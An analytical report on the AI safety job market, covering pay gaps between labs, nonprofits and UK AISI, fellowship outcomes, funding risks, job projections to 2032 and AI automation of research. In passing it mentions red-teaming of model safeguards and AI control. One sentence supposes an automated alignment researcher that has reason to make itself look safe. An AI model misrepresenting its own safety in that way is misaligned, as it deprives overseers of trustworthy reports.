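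The size of the discount is uncertain because more than 90% of the offers allowed publishing, so the comparison depends on roughly a dozen that did not. The discount was also smaller, and only marginally significant, when Stern left out academic jobs. Other results are consistent with a discount, however. Among non-academic jobs, the employers that did most to encourage publishing paid about 20% less than those that did least. Only 16 of 53 scientists ranked their best-paid offer first for freedom to choose projects.

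The desire to prevent harm from AI may be a stronger or weaker motive than the desire to publish. Direct evidence from safety research is thin. In a 2024 MATS survey of its alumni, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. But the question was hypothetical and concerned only a few months' work, and MATS had chosen people who were likely to answer that way. MATS said in 2023 that it deliberately paid much less than its typical fellow could earn in an industry internship, to discourage people who mainly wanted a start in AI.

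### Posted pay at frontier labs and nonprofits

Anthropic's earlier job advertisements offered up to $340,000 for alignment research and at least $340,000 for pre-training, but the pay ranges in its newer ones overlap much more. The table compares them with several others. At Anthropic, the *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)* studies the dangers of highly autonomous AI, while *Research Engineer, Pretraining* and *Research Engineer, Universes* are capabilities jobs. At OpenAI, the *Researcher, Alignment Science* trains models to follow users' intent and admit their mistakes. The *RE/RS, Data Understanding* (2026) improves the data for pre-training, and the *Researcher, Agent Post-Training* (2026) works on a later stage of training for AI agents.

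| Job | Type of work | Posted annual salary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment | Safety | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team | Safety | $350,000–$850,000 |
| Anthropic, pre-training | Capabilities | $350,000–$850,000 |
| Anthropic, Universes | Capabilities | from $500,000 |
| OpenAI, alignment | Safety | $250,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI, agent post-training | Capabilities | $295,000–$445,000 |
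| OpenAI, pre-training data | Capabilities | $445,000–$555,000 |
| METR, running evaluations | Safety | $286,000–$503,000 |

Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that people on safety teams at frontier labs earn no less for working on safety. The job advertisements support this for some jobs. Anthropic advertises the same salary range for its red team as for pre-training, and its alignment range starts at the same salary. But the top of the alignment range is $350,000 lower, and the minimum salary for OpenAI's pre-training data job equals the maximum for its alignment job. Some of these differences may reflect seniority, since a wide range can cover everyone from a recent graduate to a team leader.

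At Anthropic, the top of the pay range for alignment jobs rose 47% during the boom, while the top of the range for pre-training jobs doubled. The illustrative model of the safety share held safety pay fixed while market pay rose, so it probably exaggerates the loss of recruits at frontier labs. The model is a better fit for employers that have little room to raise pay.

Kidd attributed the pay gap to a "nonprofit tax" rather than a safety tax, because nonprofits have no shares to give their staff and depend on donors. Kidd's examples range from roughly $100,000 to $170,000 for research scientists at FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, to more than $300,000 for most jobs at METR. The FAR.AI figure may be out of date. The gap is also larger than the difference in posted salaries, because Anthropic and OpenAI add equity to the amounts in the table. Kidd guessed that mid-level safety researchers at the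 labs earn over $1 million in total, but had no private data.

The largest offers of the boom went to very few people. In June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. OpenAI was competing with Meta for those employees, so Altman was not a neutral source. These offers have little direct effect on a new graduate's choice, but they could draw away the senior people who would supervise graduates. Kidd thought Meta's hiring campaign had also pushed up ordinary salaries at the labs.

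### Government evaluators

London allows an unusually direct comparison because Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recruit similar people there. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) pays £250,000 to £270,000. UK AISI's *Misuse Red Team* advertises for people to attack the safeguards on frontier models and report the weaknesses they find, and lists the pay at every level.

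| UK AISI level | Annual pay | Share of Anthropic's £250,000 minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | 26–30% |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | 34–38% |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | 42–46% |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | 50–54% |
| 7 | £145,000 | 58% |

Even at the highest level, someone who chose UK AISI over Anthropic would earn a salary at least 42% lower, compared with the 24% that Stern's biologists gave up to publish. Someone who can earn £145,000 in government may find it easier to give up more, though, than a biologist earning about $60,000. UK AISI also pays a pension contribution worth 28.97% of base salary, or about £21,600 at level 7, but Anthropic's offer includes equity, which could easily be worth more.

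UK AISI narrows the pay gap by adding a "technical allowance" to normal government pay. At level 7 the allowance is £70,395, almost half of total pay. Without it, the institute's best-paid researchers would earn about as much as people at level 3 do now.

UK AISI competes better on pay with academic employers than with frontier labs. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), the UK's national institute for data science and AI, offered research associates £45,505 to £51,465 and senior research associates £57,000 to £58,482. If those salaries are typical of British universities, a researcher who moves from a university to the lowest level at UK AISI gets a raise. Government evaluators should therefore find it easier to hire people early in their careers than to hire or keep senior ones, whose pay at a frontier lab can keep rising long after government pay levels off.

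The EU AI Office fits this pattern. It recruited technology specialists but struggled to fill senior posts, although slow procedures could also explain the delay. US law caps most federal salaries at a little under $200,000. That limits what the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's evaluator, can offer people who could earn $350,000 or more at Anthropic.

Security checks narrow the choice further. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. But two common levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. Not every job needs clearance, but the Misuse Red Team strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorism check. A graduate of an American university who has never lived in the UK could therefore be at a disadvantage, even if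 their research is strong.

Government evaluators can lose staff even if the share of researchers working on safety stays the same. If a UK AISI researcher moves to Anthropic's alignment team, the number of safety researchers doesn't change, but the government has one fewer person who can check Anthropic's work. Competition for these researchers is probably growing, since Kidd reported that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year. Public evaluators could therefore be short of experienced people even while safety research is growing.

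### Computing power, status and job security

The labs' other advantage is access to their own newest models, which matters more for some topics than others. Kidd said that much excellent work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, uses openly available models that are somewhat behind the best. Research on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one benefits more from the strongest models. Hardly anyone at MATS had run short of computing power, even when the budget was only $12,000 per fellow, and most spent far less.

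Employers with good resources often pay well too. In Stern's data, jobs with cutting-edge equipment paid more, although that result did not hold up without the academic jobs. A frontier lab can offer both, which makes it harder for a university to compensate for low pay with interesting work. UK AISI has an unusual advantage because it promises ample computing power and access to several developers' models before release. It also lets staff publish and pursue research without pressure to improve a product.

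A safety team at an AI lab may not get enough computing power. Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. When Leike left in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed.

Status is harder to measure, but a well-known employer attracts applicants. Kidd believed that Anthropic's fellowship accepted about 2% of applicants, compared with about 7% for MATS, and attributed the difference partly to Anthropic's name. MATS also had more places. Reputation can also help participants after a program ends. In a 2025 MATS survey, 30 alumni said the program had helped by strengthening their résumé, almost as many as the 32 who said it had improved their skills.

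Job security varies more within safety research than between safety and capabilities. Many newcomers work independently on grants, which can end after a few months. One MATS alumnus who had been applying for safety jobs for years wrote that "working with short term grants is too stressful for me now." The Turing Institute's research posts are also fixed-term. A capabilities job at a large company would look more secure to someone in either position, at least while the boom lasts. Some people who would accept lower pay to work in safety may still leave because they cannot find a stable job in it.

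### Where fellows went

The 2024 MATS survey covered people from its first four programs, which ended in summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on AI control (methods for keeping an untrustworthy model from doing harm). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

The 78% total for alignment includes people without a regular job and leaves out the 54% of alumni, roughly 85 people, who did not reply. Anyone who had left the field would have had less reason to reply. If one in ten of those who did not reply worked on capabilities, about 6% of all alumni did.

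According to a correction to the survey, two more alumni who answered too late for the statistics also described their work as capabilities. The original number was so small that including them would raise the share to about 4%. The label fit some of the three cases better than others. One person was on Anthropic's pre-training team, one worked on both alignment and pre-training there, and the third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve AI safety.

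In a broader review of the online profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and ERA, about 4.5%, or around 30, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Using profiles avoids gaps from people not replying to a survey, but the reviewer worked quickly, with help from AI tools, and had no formal definition of safety work. Some of the 30 could be in policy or security instead of capabilities, and the count misses capabilities work at other companies.

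The 4.5% figure is an average, and the share could also vary widely between programs. The group included people from policy and journalism fellowships, few of whom could have joined a pre-training team. About a third of the group had been through MATS. If all 30 came from MATS, its share would be 14%.

More recent MATS figures suggest that capabilities work is less rare than the 2024 survey implied. Kidd said 80% of 446 alumni had found permanent jobs in AI safety, counting some independent researchers with grants. MATS's career records show about eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. Together, these imply that around 10% of alumni, or 45 people, work on capabilities.

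The 2025 survey reports an even higher share, with about 95% of 106 alumni at AI safety organizations. That figure deserves little weight, because MATS's own summary of the same data gives a range of 50% to more than 80%, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to respond. Taken together, these records suggest that most technical fellows stay in safety and between a few percent and a tenth go into capabilities.

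### Moves between safety and capabilities teams

People can move between capabilities and safety jobs fairly easily because the skills are so similar. OpenAI's alignment team asks for experience training and debugging large models, and lists post-training, which a capabilities researcher could have learned on the agent team. Anthropic asks alignment applicants for only some familiarity with safety research. UK AISI says its technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some people accept lower pay to work in government, but it does not say how many.

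Because safety and capabilities jobs require similar skills, it is also easy to leave safety work. The two MATS alumni involved in pre-training at Anthropic did not have to change city or field, and possibly not even employer, to move between safety and capabilities. The move may also be gradual, as it could be for the person whose job combined both.

Researchers who leave a lab's safety team may continue safety research elsewhere. Leike, for example, left OpenAI and became a co-leader of alignment science at Anthropic, so the field kept an experienced leader that OpenAI lost. The field more clearly loses a safety researcher who leaves in protest and then does something unrelated to AI, but that person would not be included in a count of people moving into capabilities.

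### Whether safety training feeds capabilities work

Critics of fellowships worry about the minority of fellows who go into capabilities. In 2023, MATS published a reply to accusations that training programs supplied talent to AI companies. It argued that most of its fellows would have worked in AI anyway, because the typical fellow was already a master's or doctoral student in a technical subject and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS also estimated that adding one typical fellow to safety had as much impact as adding 5 to 10 typical researchers to capabilities, because safety had more easy problems left and much capabilities work achieved little.

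That estimate came from an organization defending its own program, but a simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10 to 1. If a program trains 1,000 more people and half go into each field, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, a ratio of 7 to 1. Safety grows relative to capabilities even though the program added 500 capabilities researchers.

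More generally, if s trainees go into safety and c go into capabilities, the balance improves when:

**(1,000 + s) ÷ (10,000 + c) > 1,000 ÷ 10,000**

The program helps if s is more than a tenth of c, which means that more than one in 11 trainees, or about 9%, choose safety. The share is far higher than that in every record of where fellows went.

The calculation assumes that the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is what matters. That would be reasonable if dangerous AI arrived sooner in proportion to the number of capabilities researchers and safety work could be measured in hours. In the example, AI would then arrive about 5% sooner, but researchers would still have done 43% more safety work by then. The assumption would be less reasonable if safety depends on things that take years no matter how many people work on them, such as passing laws or agreeing on international standards.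 In that case, adding safety researchers could not fully make up for the harm done by any acceleration.

It also assumes that trainees who go into capabilities are no more productive than the people already there. This may be wrong, because fellowships select strongly for ability. If each of these trainees did as much as five ordinary capabilities researchers, and those who chose safety were average, a third of trainees would have to choose safety for the program to break even. That is still well below the recorded shares.

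The most doubtful assumption is that none of the trainees would have entered either field without the program. Suppose the 500 who went into capabilities would otherwise have stayed out of AI. The program would then make the balance worse if more than about 429 (86%) of the 500 who went into safety would have done so anyway. MATS's argument about its fellows' backgrounds supports the opposite conclusion, since people already training for AI careers might have gone into capabilities without the program. Records of where fellows ended up cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

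In the 2024 survey, 78% of alumni thought their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS. This suggests the program affected their research, although people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done. One alumnus probably would not have gone into technical research without it, and was not confident that doing so was for the better.

Some critics would object even if every fellow joined a safety team. They point out that methods like RLHF help the labs commercially and may fail on systems much more capable than people. On this view, the calculation counts some capabilities work as safety work. The objection is strongest for work that improves products and weakest for evaluation and oversight, which can give a company or government reasons to delay a release.

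The direct effect of fellowships on capabilities looks small compared with the size of the labs. *AI safety undervalues founders* describes an influential 2022 memo that opposed rapid growth in the safety field because it could lower quality. Frontier AI companies still doubled or tripled in size each year afterward. About 30 fellowship alumni work outside the safety teams at the four companies in Olson's count, which together have more than 11,000 employees. Even if all 30 worked on capabilities, they would make up less than 0.3% of those employees.

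However, headcounts may miss the largest effects. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic grew partly out of a community worried about the risks of advanced AI. Critics who attribute those companies to that community conclude that its efforts to attract talent may have done more for capabilities than for safety. Defenders reply that the community also created much of the field of safety research, and that AI now attracts so much money that one more program can hardly speed it up. The defenders' argument is stronger for ordinary hires than for founders, because a single new frontier lab could affect the pace of AI more than several hundred fellows who join existing labs.

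## What the cycles imply for 2027 to 2032

Nobody can reliably predict when the AI boom will end, so this section projects the number of safety jobs under three conditions: steady growth, a two-year freeze on new jobs, and AI doing much of the junior research. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that there were 600 technical FTEs in 2025, and the projections start from that figure.

### Three projections

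The assumptions are:

- **All projections:** jobs grow by 21% in 2026, to about 730. Each year 10% of researchers leave the field, which is an invented figure.
- **Steady growth:** jobs keep growing by 21% a year.
- **Two-year freeze:** employers add no jobs in 2027 or 2028 but replace people who leave. Growth of 21% resumes in 2029.
- **Automation:** half of the jobs in 2026 are junior. From 2027, junior jobs shrink by 20% a year, while employers want 21% more senior researchers each year. Each year 20% of juniors become senior.

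Under automation, the result depends on whether employers can find senior researchers outside the field, so the table shows both extremes.

| | Steady growth | Two-year freeze | Automation, all senior jobs filled | Automation, promotion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 2026 | 730 | 730 | 730 | 730 |
| Jobs in 2028 | 1,060 | 730 | 760 | 650 |
| Jobs in 2030 | 1,560 | 1,060 | 930 | 570 |
| Jobs in 2032 | 2,280 | 1,560 | 1,230 | 480 |
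| People hired from outside, 2027–2032 | 2,290 | 1,370 | 1,010 | 130 |

The steady-growth figures are sensitive to the growth rate, which is uncertain. At 15% a year there would be about 1,600 jobs in 2032, and at 26% about 3,030.

The freeze would cut openings by two thirds without anyone losing a job. Employers would hire about 73 people in 2027 instead of 225, and might hire even fewer, because people are less likely to leave when other jobs are scarce. The freeze would also come at a bad time. The large classes that entered college in 2023 and 2024 graduate in 2027 and 2028, and hiring would resume just as the smaller classes finish.

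Under automation, newcomers lose far more than the field's total size shows. If employers fill every senior job, the field still grows by 70% in six years but has only 130 junior openings. With the same split between junior and senior jobs, steady growth would provide about 1,890. If employers can only promote their own juniors, the number of senior researchers peaks in 2029 and then falls, because too few juniors remain to replace those who leave.

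### Whether falling enrollment would leave places empty

MATS had about 18 applicants and five finalists for each of its 120 places in summer 2026. Applications would have to fall by about 94%, or the number of finalists by 80%, before there were too few people to fill the places. The enrollment figures show no drop close to that size. The number of new computer science doctoral students fell by an estimated 28% over two years. If applications fell by the same percentage, MATS would still have about 1,590 applicants, or 13 per place.

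The smaller undergraduate classes will also take years to affect fellowships. Someone who started college at 18 in fall 2026 will turn 27, the median age of MATS fellows, in 2035.

The quality of the people admitted could fall much sooner. Mentors ranked only 189 of the summer 2026 applicants, or 1.6 per place. If 70 of them had taken better-paid jobs instead of applying, total applications would have fallen by only 3%, but there would have been 119 ranked applicants for 120 places. Mentors would probably have filled the places by ranking others, but some places would have gone to weaker candidates.

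Growth in places could have the same effect. If MATS added 21% more places each year, it would have about 310 in summer 2031. A pool of 1,590 applicants would still provide about five per place. But if the share who met mentors' 2026 standard stayed the same, only about 136 would qualify, fewer than half the number needed. Falling enrollment therefore threatens quality more if the field keeps growing than if it stops.

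### Safety funding and AI share prices

A slump in AI shares is a likely cause of a freeze, because much of the money for safety research depends on them. The field has already lost one large funder whose money came from a single volatile industry. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX set up this charity, the FTX Future Fund, in February 2022. The fund aimed to spend up to $1 billion that year (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*). By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, not all of them related to AI (CryptoRank, *Academic world in panic as collapse of FTX leaves grants in jeopardy*).

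FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Some researchers never received the money its Future Fund had promised them, and a doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge had to drop out. People who had already received grants worried they would have to return them. US law lets a bankrupt company demand back payments it made in the 90 days before filing, and FTX had two years to bring such claims, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. Howcroft found that some researchers were trying to repay their grants before being ordered to.

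FTX's collapse hurt individuals badly, but it did not stop the field from doubling in size by 2025. Other funders gave more, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It spent about $7 million on AI safety in 2022 and about $13 million in its first funding round of 2023 alone, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The AI industry also boomed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed.

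A slump in AI shares would be harder to absorb because it would affect several funders at once. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Coefficient Giving has relied mainly on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, whose parent company Meta is now spending heavily on AI. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion. The foundation planned to spend $25 billion on health and making society more resilient to AI.

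Anthropic and its staff could soon give more than any of the older funders. The company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. A month earlier, *Anthropic (ANTH.PVT) Pledges 5% Equity To Public Benefit* (Prior, 2026) valued the same 5% at roughly $100 billion, based on a rumored valuation of $2.2 trillion.

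Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders' pledge is voluntary and that they can revoke it. Anthropic matches its employees' gifts by up to three to one, so a lower share price would reduce both the gifts and the match. Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The AI sector was already volatile when Anthropic went public, with high borrowing costs and turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia.

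Still, these sums are much larger than the safety field would need. If each researcher costs $400,000 a year including computing, which is a guess, the 2,280 researchers in the steady-growth projection would cost about $910 million in 2032. The founders' $112 billion, spent evenly over 20 years, would provide $5.6 billion a year. Safety would need 16% of that at the November share price, or about a third if the price halved. But many of these donors may prefer other causes, such as global health and animal welfare, and the few people who assess safety grants are already short of time.

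A freeze is therefore more likely to come from delayed gifts than from a lack of wealth. Donors may not want to sell when prices are low, and a nonprofit can't responsibly hire people based on a promise that the donor can withdraw. Steady growth would require about 150 more jobs than the freeze in 2027 and 340 more in 2028, which would cost roughly $200 million over the two years. Donors could prevent the freeze by selling shares early and setting aside that much cash, though someone would have to keep paying for the jobs afterward.

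### Whether government jobs would be steadier

Government budgets do not fall automatically when AI share prices do, so public agencies that evaluate AI models could keep hiring through an industry slump. They might also get stronger candidates, as Florida's schools did in recessions. Laws that require governments to test AI models could create steady demand for evaluators, as Florida's class-size law did for teachers.

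Politics is the greater risk, as physicists found around 1970 and CyberCorps students found in 2025. An AI slump that hurt the wider economy could also cut tax revenue.

Governments also employ too few safety researchers to make up for a general hiring freeze. If they have a tenth of the 730 jobs and keep adding 21% a year while everyone else stops growing, they add only 34 openings over two years to the 145 that come from replacing people who leave. But those jobs could be disproportionately important, because public evaluators would still have staff to check the frontier labs when the labs were under pressure to save money.

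### How much junior research AI can do

The evidence that AI can take over junior research became much stronger in 2026. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance explained most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

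If progress has doubled, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. Models improve through more computing power as well as better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms also takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally:

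**algorithmic progress = √(research labor × computing power for experiments)**

If computing power stays the same, labor has to increase by a factor of four to nine, the square of two to three. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The figure is very uncertain, though Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

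*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) offers more direct evidence from a small experiment. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. With Fable 5, they matched the older model's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. However, the experiment covered only one task, and success on it was easy to measure.

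AI can also work alone for longer. METR measures this by the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length doubled every four months in METR's original data. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

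Agents may already be competing with junior staff for money. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. At that rate, agent use over a 12-week fellowship would come to $144,000, three times MATS's largest computing budget.

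Models' judgment is improving more slowly. METR asked models to design new evaluations, a central part of safety research, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. But METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the weakness may not last.

Agents also do worse on everyday work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that extrapolations from METR's measure give task lengths 33 times as long as agents can reliably handle at OpenAI.

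Fewer people could still produce more safety research if AI helped them enough. In the worst automation projection, each of the 480 remaining researchers would have to do 4.7 times as much as a researcher under steady growth. Cotra's estimate suggests this is possible, but it concerns capabilities work at one company with a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that faster progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Worst-case claims about safety are harder to check, so AI is likely to speed up capabilities work more than safety work, at least at first.

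OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research. People would still have to decide whether to trust the results, particularly if the system had a reason to make itself look safe. OpenAI's work in mathematics gives some idea of how much checking this could take. It released a large set of AI-generated results on October 6, 2026, and the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. More automated research could therefore create jobs for people who can find mistakes, but few newcomers are ready for those jobs.

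### Whether a doctorate begun now would finish in time

A student who applies for a doctorate now would start in fall 2027 and finish in 2032 or 2033. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and found it plausible that the company's research will be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. If OpenAI meets its goal or Todd's extrapolation holds, AI could be doing most technical research before the student has finished a year of courses.

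In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. Institutions may also change more slowly than AI does. Even at OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system. Regulators, courts and standards bodies may need human experts to examine and defend safety claims long after AI can write them. If so, a doctorate finished in 2032 could still be very useful, especially in an oversight role.

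Suppose someone who starts safety work in 2027 produces one unit of research a year, while someone who first spends five years on a doctorate produces half a unit a year as a student and two units a year afterward. The second person's total output catches up in mid-2034, or in 2037 if their doctoral research contributes nothing to safety. Under these assumptions, a doctorate is the worse choice for anyone who expects human research to lose its value before mid-2034, although a student who changes their mind can leave early.

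The comparison changes if AI replaces junior researchers first. If junior work disappears in 2030 and the person without a doctorate has not learned enough to do senior work, they stop at three units, and the person with the doctorate passes them within a few months of graduating. So a doctorate could remain worthwhile even if AI advances quickly, provided the student learns judgment rather than skills agents already have, and judgment stays valuable for some years after routine research loses its value. A job or fellowship with a good supervisor could teach the same judgment sooner, but those places would be scarce if employers were cutting junior jobs.
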